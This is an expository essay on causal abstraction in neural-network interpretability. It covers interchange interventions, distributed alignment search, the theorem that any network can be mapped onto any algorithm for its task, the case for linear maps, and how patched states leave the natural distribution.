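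This might never show up in ordinary patient records. If every patient happened to have the same HDL level, total cholesterol would predict the risk score perfectly. But it would be an unreliable guide for choosing a treatment, because a treatment might change HDL.

One remedy is to split total cholesterol into separate variables for LDL and HDL. Another is to permit fewer interventions. If the only available drugs act on LDL, total cholesterol is an adequate stand-in. Interchange interventions are also restricted, because they insert only values that occur on some input. But they don't guarantee success, because the group of activations behind one variable of an algorithm may take a different value on every input. There are then an enormous number of ways to realise "the first pair matches", and researchers test a sample and hope that the rest behave the same way.

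### The same state in other variables

Trained networks rarely have the tidy layout of the hand-built one. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe an attempt to find the same/different algorithm in a network trained on the task. The researchers could not find groups of neurons that corresponded to B1 and B2, but they did find the algorithm after rotating the coordinates used to describe a hidden layer.

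A rotation is one kind of translation. In general, a translation is a one-to-one change of variables, so that the old values fix the new ones and the new values fix the old ones. If F stands for the network's functions taken together, the functions of the translated model are

F*(v*) = τ(F(τ⁻¹(v*)))

The translated model converts the new values back into the old ones, applies the network's own functions, and converts the result into new values. This loses no information, and the translated model is always an exact transformation of the original.

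The small network from earlier (h1 = a + b, h2 = a − b, y = h1 + h2) changes a great deal under translation. Let u be half the sum of h1 and h2, and v half their difference. Then:

u = a

v = b

y = 2u

With (1, 0) as the base and (0, 1) as the source, patching h1 had no effect. Patching u while holding v fixed changes u from 1 to 0. This sets both h1 and h2 to 0, and the output falls from 2 to 0, which is the source's output. Patching v alone never changes the output.

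In the old variables, b was a contributing cause of y along two routes that cancelled. In the new ones, b affects only v, and v affects nothing, so b isn't a contributing cause of y. The two models describe the same behavior in every state of the machine but differ in what it means to change one variable and hold the rest fixed. The strange output of 3 is still possible in the new variables. It came from h1 = 2 and h2 = 1, which is now u = 1.5 and v = 0.5, and no input produces that value of u.

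Anyone who allows translations assumes that the variables in the code are not automatically the ones that matter. Someone might object that h1 is the real variable, since the program stores h1 and never stores u. That would be a good reason to prefer h1 when describing what the program's lines do, but it is a weaker reason when describing how the network gets from a to y, because the last step adds h1 and h2 and so depends only on their sum, which is 2u.

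An experimenter could do almost anything to a network's functions and call it setting a new variable, so Geiger and colleagues require the permitted operations to behave like ordinary settings in two respects. Setting two different variables must give the same result in either order, and setting one variable twice must leave only the second setting in force. Suppose an activation holds the number 347. Setting the tens digit to 9 and the units digit to 2 gives 392 in either order. These operations qualify, so we can treat the digits as variables even though the program stores only the whole number. "Replace 0 with 1 and 1 with 0" doesn't qualify, because doing it twice restores the original value. Every translation yields operations that pass this test.

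The last definition combines the other two. H is an abstraction-under-translation of L if there is a translation τ such that

H is a constructive abstraction of τ(L)

We first apply a one-to-one change of variables to the network's activations, then group the new variables. The definition now assumes only that some such change would separate the network's different roles, even if individual activations mix them.

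### Searching for the right directions

Nobody can guess a suitable rotation for a layer with thousands of activations, so researchers train one. Their usual method is distributed alignment search, which looks for a few directions in a layer, like those in the Othello network, that play the part of one variable of the algorithm. The search goes as follows:

1. Choose a variable of the algorithm, a place in the network, and the number of directions to look for. Let R be a matrix with these directions as its columns, at right angles to each other and of length 1. At first they are arbitrary.
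2. Run the network on a base and a source. Replace the base's activations h_base with h_base + R(Rᵀh_source − Rᵀh_base). This gives the base run the source's amount of each chosen direction and leaves everything at right angles to them unchanged.
3. Work out what the algorithm would output after the matching interchange intervention.
4. Adjust R to make that output more probable, keeping the network's own weights fixed.
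5. Repeat for many pairs, then measure how well the final directions do.

In the small network, a successful search for the variable a would find the direction in which h1 and h2 rise together, and patching along that direction is the same as patching u.

The usual measure of success is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interventions on which the network and the algorithm agree. If P is the probability with which the experimenter draws each intervention, and 1[…] is 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise, it is the average

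IIA = E_{i drawn from P} 1[output of τ(Run(L_i)) = output of Run(H_ω(i))]

If the base and the source are always the same input, this is simply the network's accuracy at matching the algorithm on ordinary runs.

The measure is more lenient than the equation it replaces. It compares only outputs, whereas an exact transformation requires agreement on every variable of the algorithm. It also depends on P, and an average can hide a cluster of failures. Beckers and colleagues have proposed using the largest error over all interventions instead, though a single bad case is then enough to produce a high error.

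An accuracy also means little without a comparison. Suppose somebody aligns B1 with activations that have no effect on anything, in a network that gets every ordinary input right. Patching those activations never changes the network's output. The algorithm's output also stays the same whenever the first pair has the same status in base and source, which is true of 128 of the 256 combinations, so this alignment scores 50%.

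### Six months after August

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) used distributed alignment search to study how Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model's internal representations of the months lie roughly in a circle, so one might expect it to go round the circle to the answer.

Their algorithm had variables for the starting month, the number of months to add (the offset), and the answer. They looked for each variable at the last position in the text, after each step of processing, using at most 8 directions for the months task. Successfully patching the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" makes the model answer "December", two months after October.

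The results changed sharply at the MLP in layer 18, a block of neurons that processes each position separately. Patches of the starting month and of the offset agreed with the algorithm more than 95% of the time when made in the activations entering this block. Accuracy for the starting month was about 80 percentage points lower in the activations just after it, and accuracy for the answer reached 100% after layer 18. Feucht and colleagues concluded that this block combines the two inputs. The low score for the starting month is weaker evidence than the high scores, since it shows only that the search found no small set of directions that worked.

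The model seems to add first and convert the sum into a month in later layers, so a perfect score for "the answer" does not show that layer 18 passes on a month. To test this, the researchers inserted the activations from month questions into plain sums of the form "a+b=". If the source was "six months after August", the expected result was 14, because August is the eighth month. The model gave the expected sum in over 60% of cases, counting some in which it was exactly 100 too high for unclear reasons. It never answered with a month. Two questions with the same answer but different sums, such as 3 and 15 for March, also led to different numbers.

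The algorithm with months merges values that the one with sums keeps separate, so both can be good abstractions if the merged values have the same effects. Here they don't always. The right answer to "twenty months after October" is June, and the sum is 30. Llama gets this question wrong. Yet when Feucht and colleagues patched from month questions that the model had answered wrongly, 63% of the interventions produced the correct sum. A 30 in the middle of the network is therefore not interchangeable with a 6, though both should become "June". Like total cholesterol, "the answer month" merges values with different effects at that layer, so the sum is the better variable. The score of 100% doesn't contradict this, because it covers only the interventions used to compute it.

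### Causal scrubbing

Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed a different test, causal scrubbing, in 2022. It also starts from an algorithm and an alignment, but the experimenter makes swaps that shouldn't matter if the algorithm is right. An activation aligned with B1 gets its value from a random input on which B1 has the same value, and activations that the algorithm treats as irrelevant get values from any input. The experimenter makes these swaps throughout the network at once and measures how much of the network's performance remains.

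As Geiger and colleagues point out, scrubbing uses the algorithm only to select inputs and never intervenes on it. An interchange intervention tests whether the output changes when the algorithm predicts it should, while scrubbing tests whether the output stays the same when it should. Scrubbing is good at exposing information that the algorithm wrongly omits, but it can miss an activation that the algorithm wrongly includes. If that activation does nothing, replacing it with an equivalent value doesn't hurt performance.

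### No computation without abstraction

Geiger, Harding and Icard use these definitions to explain what it takes for a physical system to carry out a particular computation, an old question in the philosophy of mind. Their principle, "no computation without abstraction", is that a system L implements a computational model H only if H is an abstraction-under-translation of L.

The principle assumes that we can describe both the system and the computation as causal models, and that a computational explanation of behaviour is a causal explanation. Geiger, Harding and Icard adopt the second assumption without defending it, and acknowledge that some philosophers reject it. These models treat causes as difference-makers, so the principle doesn't require one state to necessitate the next, or to produce it in any sense stronger than making a difference to it.

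It states only a necessary condition, so implementation may require something more, such as meaning. Jerry Fodor held that there is no computation without representation, and the algorithm for the same/different task sounds as if it is about something. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that a state represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the state can misrepresent the property. B2 meets all three conditions. If the second pair consists of two smiling faces and an experimenter sets B2 to "no match", B2 misrepresents the faces, and the network's answer will be wrong as a result. On this account, activations get their meaning from the causal role that the abstraction assigns them. Others think meaning needs an independent source, which could then help determine what a system computes.

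The choice of translation is also open, and it can change which algorithm a circuit matches. Consider the earlier circuit that never uses its first inner value. Its inner values are D1 (whether the first pair matches) and D2 (the final answer, computed from all four inputs at once). Let B1 be D1, and let B2 be 1 if D1 and D2 are equal and 0 otherwise. This one-to-one change of variables turns the circuit into exactly the algorithm that compares the two pairs separately.

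On the input (1, 0, 1, 1), only the second pair matches, so the answer is "different". In the algorithm, setting B1 to 1 should change the answer to "same". Overwriting D1 alone has no effect on the circuit's output, but under this translation, to intervene on B1 the experimenter fixes D1 at 1 and also replaces D2's function with one that checks only whether the second pair matches. D2 then becomes 1 and the circuit outputs "same", matching the algorithm. Many people would object that the experimenter has rebuilt the circuit to behave like the algorithm.

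Geiger, Harding and Icard take this objection seriously, but they are inclined to treat their condition as sufficient as well as necessary. The translated interventions do give an experimenter separate, predictable control over B1 and B2, which is what a causal explanation should offer on an interventionist view. Anyone who thinks the circuit doesn't implement the algorithm has to rule out some translations, and the principle itself rules out none. Without such a limit, however, almost any algorithm is an abstraction of almost any network that solves the task.

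## If a network can be mapped onto any algorithm, does the mapping find anything?

Philosophers raised this problem about physical objects before it came up for neural networks. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, an abstract machine that steps from state to state by fixed rules. For example, a rock can be mapped onto a machine without inputs that alternates between states A and B. The rock is never in exactly the same physical condition twice, since its temperature drifts and its atoms move. If its conditions over four seconds are s1, s2, s3 and s4, and we define A as "s1 or s3" and B as "s2 or s4", the rock goes through A, B, A, B, just as the machine does. John Searle suggested in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some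 pattern of molecular movements in the wall has the program's structure. He concluded that a physical object computes only relative to someone who interprets it as computing.

Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that such mappings cover only what actually happened. His definition of implementation requires that the rock would have gone on to A if it had started in B, and Putnam's mapping gives no reason to think it would have. But he also found this requirement too weak on its own. An object containing a clock and a dial can meet it for any automaton without inputs, because the clock puts the object in a new state at every moment and the dial supplies spare states for everything that doesn't happen. He therefore turned to machines whose states have several components, and required that each component correspond to a separate part of the object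 and that the parts affect one another as the components do.

Causal abstraction requires the mapping to hold under interventions and for each variable separately. For neural networks, these requirements don't block the triviality arguments, although Geiger and colleagues note that many people presumed requirements of this kind would.

### Why any algorithm fits

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that a network which does a task can be matched with any algorithm for that task, under five conditions:

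- The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as texts and digital images can.
- Different inputs give different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- From every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm, with an activation for each variable in the right order and at least one to spare in every layer.
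- The network does the task.

The alignment may use any one-to-one change of variables within a layer. The interventions insert only values that arise on some input or on a run that already contains such interventions. The experimenter overwrites activations but does not change the network's functions, unlike in the last section's example of the rebuilt circuit.

The small network from earlier (h1 = a + b, h2 = a − b, y = h1 + h2), which always outputs 2a, shows how the proof works. A contrived algorithm with the same outputs first sets M to 1 if a and b are equal and to 0 otherwise. It then outputs 2b if M is 1 and 2(1 − b) if M is 0. On the input (1, 0), M is 0 and the output is 2. Setting M to 1 should change the output to 0.

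Patching h2 from (1, 1) into (1, 0) gives 1 + 0 = 1, which the algorithm never outputs. So h2 does not correspond to M, even though it is 0 exactly when a and b are equal.

So we describe the hidden layer with two new variables, m and r. We number the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) from 1 to 4, and on an ordinary run both m and r equal the number of the input. M is 1 when m is 1 or 4. Patching m from (1, 1) into (1, 0) then gives m = 4 and r = 3. No ordinary run has this combination, so we are free to decide which activations it stands for. M is 1 because m = 4, and b is 0 because r = 3, so the algorithm outputs 0. We therefore let the combination stand for h1 = 5 and h2 = −5, which the network adds to get 0.

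There are 12 mixed combinations. The algorithm outputs 0 for six of them and 2 for the other six, and we can give each its own unused pair of activations that sums to the correct output, such as (6, −6) or (6, −4). The ordinary states keep their original activations. Interchange intervention accuracy is now 100% over all 16 pairs of base and source.

The network only added two numbers. We worked out the algorithm's answer for every combination in advance and chose activations that would produce it.

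The general proof works the same way, one layer at a time. Each new variable identifies the whole state of its layer, which is enough to recover the algorithm's variable. For the mixed combinations, the proof needs enough unused activations that lead to the right output. If one setting of the activations leads clearly to some output, so do all the settings close to it, because small changes in activations make small changes in the output scores. Each output therefore has a continuous region of settings, which contains more points than there are whole numbers. The inputs and permitted interventions can produce only as many combinations as there are whole numbers, so there are always enough unused activations.

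This recipe needs real numbers with unlimited digits, since a single variable has to identify the whole input. A 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible values, far fewer than there are English sentences, so no chip could carry out the construction exactly. The theorem also doesn't show that training on a limited sample could find such a map. Sutter and colleagues describe their construction as a form of extreme overfitting, and ran experiments to see how close trainable maps come to it.

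### Which maps can researchers actually train?

The experiments compared maps of increasing power. The weakest could only pick out neurons, and a stronger one could rotate a layer's activations, as distributed alignment search does. The most powerful was a reversible neural network, which can transform the activations nonlinearly but still allows the original activations to be recovered exactly.

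One task was the earlier one about two pairs of items, with each item represented by a list of four numbers. The trained network had three hidden layers of 16 neurons and got more than 99% of ordinary inputs right. Sutter and colleagues trained each map on 1,280,000 interventions and tested it on 10,000 others. They tried three algorithms. The first checks each pair separately and compares the results. The second checks only the first pair and the third just copies the first item, and both then do the rest in a single step.

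With a rotation as the map, accuracy for the two algorithms that check pairs fell substantially in the third layer. Earlier researchers had found the same pattern, which seems to show where in the network the results of the checks are available. With the reversible network as the map, the pattern vanished and accuracy was close to perfect in every layer. The most powerful map also reached over 80% in the first layer of an untrained network with random weights, where guessing would be right about half the time. Simpler maps steadily improved as training went on.

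For the algorithm that copies the first item, however, accuracy stayed near 50% with every map used, although the theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists if its conditions hold. When trained on only 1,000 examples, the map reached over 99% accuracy on those examples, but it reached no more than 55% on the full training set. It seems to have been too small to memorise so many cases.

The activations still contained the information about the first item. In ten samples of 1,280,000 inputs each, no two inputs gave the same activations. But the network had made some of the differences very small. Sutter and colleagues measured the smallest distance they could find between the activations of two inputs, both when the algorithm's checks of the two pairs gave the same results for both inputs and when the results differed.

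| | Same results for both pairs | Different results |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.085 | 0.16 |
| First hidden layer | 0.00057 | 0.011 |
| Third hidden layer | 0.00033 | 0.015 |

By the third layer the second distance is about 45 times the first, compared with about twice in the input. To track the first item, a map has to separate states that the network has pushed together, whereas states with different check results are already far apart. So even a very flexible search finds some algorithms more easily than others, and the difference reflects something the network does.

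The other task was indirect object identification, in which the model has to predict who receives a gift. Sutter and colleagues used Pythia, a family of language models whose developers released copies from many stages of training. The models had between 31 million and 410 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB, as in "A and B … A gave it to", or ABBA. It outputs B for ABAB and A for ABBA.

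With interventions in the middle layer, the reversible network reached 100% accuracy in randomly initialised models of every size. It also aligned the algorithm with the fully trained 31-million and 70-million-parameter models, which never learn the task, but less accurately than it did before they were trained. For the 410-million-parameter model, which starts to learn the task around training step 3,000, the result depended on how powerful the map was.

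| Map | When it reached near-perfect accuracy |
|---|---|
| Reversible network with 8 layers | At every stage, including random weights |
| Reversible network with 4 layers | At most stages, with a dip at step 1,000 |
| Reversible network with 1 or 2 layers | Only as training advanced |
| Rotation | Only approximately, and only in the fully trained model |

### Perfect scores from models that can't do the task

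These results seem to contradict the theorem, which applies only to networks that do the task. The condition is necessary because the definition fixes how we read the network's input and output. If the network gives the wrong answer on an ordinary run, an algorithm that gives the right answer cannot be an abstraction of it.

The random language models don't meet the definition either. They get a perfect score, but the score leaves out ordinary runs. When the base and the source are the same sentence, the patch replaces an activation with the value it already has. This changes nothing, whatever one-to-one map we use, so the model still gives its own answer, right or wrong. A model that can't do the task will therefore fail on many of these pairs, and can score 100% only if the test hardly ever includes them. When the source is a different sentence, the patch usually creates a combination that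 no ordinary run produces, and a powerful map can send that combination to activations that lead to the right name.

A network that does a task maps onto every algorithm that does the same task, but the claim that any network maps onto any algorithm is too strong. When a network doesn't do the task, a powerful map can still score highly by doing the task itself. Rotations also have this problem to some extent, since Sutter and colleagues found that they sometimes scored higher than the model did on ordinary sentences.

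Probing raised the same problem. A powerful enough probe can learn to compute a concept from activations that only preserve the input, so its success doesn't show that the network computed the concept. Some researchers proposed limiting how much a probe could memorise, and others weighed its accuracy against its complexity, but they never agreed on a solution. Interventions were supposed to improve on probing by testing what the network uses. But with an unrestricted map, an intervention tests whether the later layers can produce the right output from *some* state, and almost any network can do that.

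### Is control enough?

Geiger and colleagues suggest that the theorem might be welcome. Its proof shows how to manipulate a network in terms of an algorithm's concepts, and it guarantees the kind of control that interventionists look for, the ability to set one variable without changing the others. They compare the theorem with other results that have usually been welcomed, such as Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 argument that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system.

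To set M to 1 on the input (1, 0) in the small network, someone has to look up the combination m = 4, r = 3 in the table and write 5 and −5 into the activations. This works every time, but whoever made the table had to know the algorithm's answer first, so we learn nothing about y from the intervention that wasn't already in the table.

By contrast, u is half the sum of h1 and h2, and the rule y = 2u applies even to values we didn't use to find it. If we set u to 7, a value it never has on an ordinary run, we can predict that y will be 14. The table has no entry for m = 7, so we could assign it any output.

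Woodward's definition of a cause doesn't distinguish the two. In a model with the variables m and r, changing m while holding r fixed changes y, so m is a direct cause of y. If we can choose any variables we like, it is very easy to find ones that make a difference. Someone who wants to say that u is a cause and m isn't has to object to m as a variable, because the experiment on m went exactly as predicted.

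Geiger and colleagues accept that the required manipulations may be too complicated for anyone to work out, let alone carry out, and that this should make us more reluctant to call the result a good explanation. They point to the difficulty Sutter and colleagues had finding maps. Sutter and colleagues did have difficulty with the algorithm that copies the first item, but not with the random language models, where training found a perfectly scoring map at every size.

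### Should the map be linear?

Most researchers avoid the problem by allowing only linear maps, such as rotations. A rotation of 16 activations has only 120 adjustable numbers. These numbers determine its effect on every state, so researchers can't add exceptions for individual states.

In the small network, no rotation makes the perverse algorithm fit. If it did, patching M from (1, 1) into (1, 0) would lower the output from 2 to 0. For this pair, patching along a single direction can lower the output no further than 1, and the direction that reaches 1 is h2, which we have already tried.

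Another reason to favour linear maps is that each neuron begins by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, so the next layer can easily pick out information that lies along a direction. Neuroscientists make a similar assumption when they look for information that a weighted sum of brain signals can recover. But after a few layers, a network can also extract information stored in much more complicated ways.

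In 2024, Róbert Csordás and colleagues found an example of variables that linear maps miss, in small recurrent networks (which process a sequence one step at a time) trained to repeat a list of symbols. Geiger and colleagues explain that each symbol had its own direction, and its place in the list determined how much it contributed along that direction. Suppose a symbol contributes 1 in first place, 0.1 in second and 0.01 in third. If the same symbol is in first and third place, the total is 1.01. Different digits of the same number then carry information about different places, and no rotation can separate them.

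Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable with a non-linear representation in pretrained large language models. The circles in which models arrange months or weekdays aren't counterexamples, because each circle lies in a plane that a linear map can pick out. Sutter and colleagues are less confident that linear maps suffice in general, and they cite evidence that models encode some concepts, including syntactic structure, non-linearly. The dilemma in their paper's title is that researchers may overlook what a network does if they use only linear maps, while unrestricted maps will fit any algorithm they look for.

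Researchers can check this on networks whose algorithm they know in advance. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, wrote six algorithms that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count. For each algorithm, they produced 100 transformers (the same type of network as GPT-2) that carry it out with at least 96% accuracy. They then measured how well a linear map turns one network's activations into another's.

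Their measure, called congruity, is near 1 if two networks' versions are indistinguishable in these comparisons, and near 0 if each network clearly resembles its own variants more than the other's. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, while pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged 0.01. Other researchers had found that GPT-2 and Pythia models use different circuits for indirect object identification. On that task, congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them.

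This is good evidence that linear comparisons can detect real differences between algorithms. It is weaker evidence about trained networks in general, because Sun and Toneva built the networks for the permutation task themselves, and such networks may be tidier than trained ones. The maps also need to be linear, because if arbitrary one-to-one maps were allowed, any two networks that keep all the information about their inputs would count as perfectly similar.

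The same goes for their definition of equivalence, under which two interpretations are equivalent if every network with one also has the other. Under the theorem's conditions and with unrestricted maps, all algorithms for a task would count as equivalent. Sun and Toneva hold that alignment with an algorithm is necessary for a good interpretation but doesn't guarantee that the network really implements the algorithm.

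### Does the explanation work on new inputs?

Geiger and colleagues' main argument is about prediction. Researchers see only a small sample of what a model does and usually want to know what it will do next. If a child solves the problem for shapes and faces by checking each pair and comparing the results, the same algorithm should work for arrows, provided the child can tell up from down. An alignment that holds only for the shapes and faces in the original test would give us no reason to expect this.

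As evidence, they cite experiments in which Jing Huang and colleagues (2025) used linear maps to locate variables in language models, then used those variables to predict how the models would handle altered versions of a task. One task is to say whether a price lies between two others. A researcher can restate the price in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira, which doesn't affect the comparison but may lead the model to answer wrongly. Roughly speaking, the models succeeded when they fitted the new question into the template they already used, and examining the internal variables helped show whether they had.

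Non-linear maps can fail this kind of test. When Sutter and colleagues trained maps for indirect object identification on sentences with one set of names and tested them on sentences with another, accuracy was low. The maps had worked on new sentences with familiar names, so they hadn't just memorized the training sentences, but they didn't capture anything in the model that handles names in general.

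Prediction thus separates most of the contrived alignments from the ones researchers want, but it doesn't define implementation. Geiger and colleagues think it is useful to have a notion of implementation that doesn't depend on how a system learns or generalises, and they require generalisation only of explanations meant to cover new cases. On their account, a network may implement a great many algorithms, only a few of which are worth mentioning.

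There is also no neutral standard for how far an explanation should generalise. An alignment might still hold when the prompts use new names but fail when they are in French. For any finite test, we can imagine a second network that behaves identically on every test input but differently on the next one. If an explanation fails on distant inputs, it may be only because the model uses a different method for them, and the explanation may still be right about the inputs it was meant to cover.

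### When the abstraction names the wrong input

Sometimes an alignment is simple, linear and perfectly accurate, and still wrong about the cause. Consider a network with two inputs:

p = x1, q = x2, y = p

The output copies p, which copies x1. The value of x2 goes into q, which nothing uses. Suppose x1 and x2 are always equal, so the only inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1).

Now suppose an algorithm has three variables, A, B and C, where B copies A and C copies B. We align A with x2, B with p, and C with y. All three variables are 0 on the input (0, 0) and 1 on (1, 1), which matches the network. If we set B to 1 on the input (0, 0), the algorithm outputs 1, and setting p to 1 in the network also makes y 1. Similarly, setting B or p to 0 on the input (1, 1) makes the output 0. The algorithm passes every test, yet it represents x2 as the cause of the output when x2 has no effect on it.

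The algorithm can predict the network's outputs correctly on the agreed range of inputs and still explain them wrongly. Every causal model depends on assumptions about its inputs, so one might exclude (1, 0), where the network outputs 1 and the algorithm outputs 0. But even on (1, 1), which is within the range, the network's output of 1 came from x1, so the algorithm's explanation was already wrong before anyone tried (1, 0).

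Another suggestion is to attach the condition "x1 = x2" to the explanation. Real networks pick up shortcuts that work on nearly all the inputs they receive, and an explanation of typical behaviour should be allowed to include such a condition. The condition would prevent readers from being misled about (1, 0), but a reader who wants to know how the network computes its output would still be told that it uses x2.

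Woodward's theory correctly implies that x2 does not cause y, because no intervention on x2 alone would change y. The abstraction test goes wrong because none of its permitted interventions changes one input without the other. If we allow (1, 0) as an input, the test rejects the algorithm. In this network we could also have found the mistake by noticing that patching q does nothing, or by reading the line p = x1 in the code.

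The same thing can happen in a language model. In many templates, two properties of a sentence always change together, such as which name occurs twice and where that name first appears. An alignment based on one property will then score as well as an alignment based on the other. Wang and colleagues avoided this mistake by intervening with source sentences that changed the two properties separately. Restricting the map to linear functions would not have helped, since both properties might have good linear representations.

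### Are any variables privileged?

The objection to m was about the choice of variable, which suggests that some variables are better than others before any experiment. Lewis faced a similar difficulty with his idea that the laws of nature belong to the simplest and most informative summary of the world. Suppose we invent a predicate F that applies to all and only the things in a world exactly like ours. "Everything is F" is then extremely simple and implies every fact. Lewis concluded that simplicity counts only when we state the summary in terms of natural properties, and that we don't get to choose which properties are natural.

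Neurons are an obvious candidate for a network's natural variables in this sense, because part of the network's arithmetic acts on each neuron separately. ReLU, for example, turns negative numbers into 0, so it changes the pair (1, −1) to (1, 0). If we first rotate the pair by 45 degrees, we get about (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The two results differ, so this step is more complicated to describe in rotated variables.

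The lists of numbers that GPT-2's layers read from and add to are different because, apart from a normalising step, the layers use them only by taking weighted sums and adding the results back in. We could rotate every list, adjust the weights to compensate, and get the same outputs. The arithmetic therefore gives no strong reason to prefer individual entries to other directions, although Sutter and colleagues cite studies that found unusually large values concentrated in particular entries.

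Researchers also disagree about how closely concepts correspond to individual neurons. Andrej Karpathy showed in 2015 that a single neuron in a language model could carry meaningful information, and Sutter and colleagues cite this among the evidence for treating neurons as the basic variables. But single neurons often carry several properties at once, which makes it hard to overwrite one without changing the others, and a network can spread one variable over many neurons.

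Another approach is to train a second network to find the variables. It learns a large collection of directions, called features, such that the original network's activations on any input are roughly a sum of a few of them. Many of these features are easy to interpret, but finding them automatically doesn't show that they are the right variables. A larger collection often splits one feature into several more specific ones, and two training runs on the same activations can produce different collections. Researchers still have to intervene on a feature to find out whether the original network uses it.

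None of these candidates is privileged in every case. In the small network, the best variable for explaining the output is u, which is neither a neuron nor anything the program stores. We prefer u to m because both its translation and the rule for the output are short: u = (h1 + h2)/2 and y = 2u. With m and r, we need a table for the translation and the whole perverse algorithm for the output.

It is reasonable to prefer the shorter description, but measuring length requires deciding which operations count as simple. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to trade a map's complexity against its accuracy. But once we choose a measure, the network determines how complex the map has to be. In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, near-perfect accuracy at first required a reversible network of at least four layers, but later in training one layer was enough. The algorithm and the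 family of maps stayed the same, so the difference came from what the model had learned.

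## What does a patched run show about ordinary runs?

Powerful alignment maps succeed by sending a network into states that no input produces. A plain patch can create such states without any map. In the small network from earlier (h1 = a + b, h2 = a − b, y = h1 + h2), the four inputs put the hidden layer in the states (0, 0), (1, −1), (1, 1) and (2, 0). Patching h1 from the input (1, 1) into a run on (1, 0) creates the state (2, 1), which none of the four inputs produces, and the output is 3. The patched state is off-distribution, meaning that ordinary inputs never produce it or do so only very rarely.

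The altered network outputs 3, and the last step of the unaltered network would return 3 if it received 2 and 1. But it doesn't follow that changing b from 0 to 1 affects the output by raising h1 on ordinary runs, where the matching fall in h2 cancels that rise.

Here the last step at least does the same thing in every state, which is to add. Other networks may do something in a patched state that they never do otherwise. Suppose the last line were

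y = h1 + h2 + 10 × ReLU(h1 + h2 − 2)

On ordinary runs h1 + h2 is 0 or 2, so the new term is 0 and the outputs are the same as before. In the state (2, 1) the new term is 10 and the output is 13. We could delete this term without changing any of the network's usual answers, but an experimenter might conclude from the output of 13 that it helps produce them.

### How easily do patches leave the ordinary states?

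Suppose the states a network reaches for some class of inputs fill a disc with centre c and radius r. Let the source be the state furthest to the right, c + (r, 0), and the base the state at the top, c + (0, r). Inserting the source's first coordinate into the base gives c + (r, r). This state is √(r² + r²) = r√2, or about 1.41r, from the centre, so it lies outside the disc.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, give this proof and then a general one. Patching single coordinates can never lead out of a set of states if and only if the set contains every combination of the values its coordinates take. Repeated patching can produce any such combination, starting with a state in the set that has the right first coordinate, then patching in the second coordinate from a state in the set that has the right value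 there, and so on. If no patch leaves the set, the finished combination must be in it. Among convex sets, which have no gaps or dents, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes meet this condition.

In the small network, h1 and h2 each take three values, but only four of the nine combinations occur. Of the 16 ways to patch h1 from one input into another, 8 create a state that no input produces. The translated variables u = (h1 + h2)/2 and v = (h1 − h2)/2, however, equal a and b, so all four combinations of 0 and 1 occur, and patching either variable always creates a state that some input produces. Whether a patch creates a state that no input produces therefore depends partly on which variables the experimenter chooses.

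The proof shows that some patches leave the set, but not how many do or how far they go. Grant and colleagues measured this for three methods, using language models based on Llama:

- Mean-difference patching adds the average difference between two conditions to an activation.
- Sparse autoencoders, which describe activations as sums of a few features, replace each activation with their approximate reconstruction of it.
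- Boundless DAS is a version of distributed alignment search that also learns how many directions to patch.

Grant and colleagues used the earth mover's distance, which is roughly how far the points of one cloud must move, on average, to turn it into another. For all three methods, the altered states were further from the natural ones than two sets of natural states were from each other. They stress that this doesn't make the methods invalid or their conclusions false.

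### When does it matter?

Some departures have no effect later in the network. In the small network, no input produces the state (1.5, 0.5), but patching it in gives an output of 2, the same as for (1, 1), because the last step uses only the sum. In general, if a layer multiplies a state h by weights W, and v is a change for which Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh. Grant and colleagues call such departures harmless, and extend the term to any change that doesn't alter the behaviour of later steps.

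A departure can undermine one claim without affecting another. Moving from (1, 1) to (1.5, 0.5) doesn't affect a claim about y, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know how much h1 contributes to y. An experimenter may make such a change deliberately, to check that the later steps ignore it.

Departures are more worrying when they switch on what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural states but affects the output after an intervention. They constructed an example with four activations, s1 to s4, and three hidden units:

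k1 = ReLU(0.75 × s1 + 0.25 × s2 + 0.5 × s4 − 0.5)

k2 = ReLU(s2 − 0.5)

k3 = ReLU(s1 + s2 − s3 − s4)

The score is k1 + k2 + k3, and a positive score means "class A". Each class has two natural states. The experimenter subtracts the average B state from the average A state, which gives (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adds this difference to each B state.

| State | s1 to s4 | k1 to k3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
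| A, one natural state | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |
| A, the other | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| B, one natural state | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| The same, after adding the difference | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| B, the other natural state | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| The same, after adding the difference | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |

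Both B states now count as A, so the experiment seems to succeed, but one of them gets its whole score from k3, which is 0 for every natural state. If the experimenter had predicted that adding the difference would make the network classify the states as A in its usual way, the output would confirm a false prediction.

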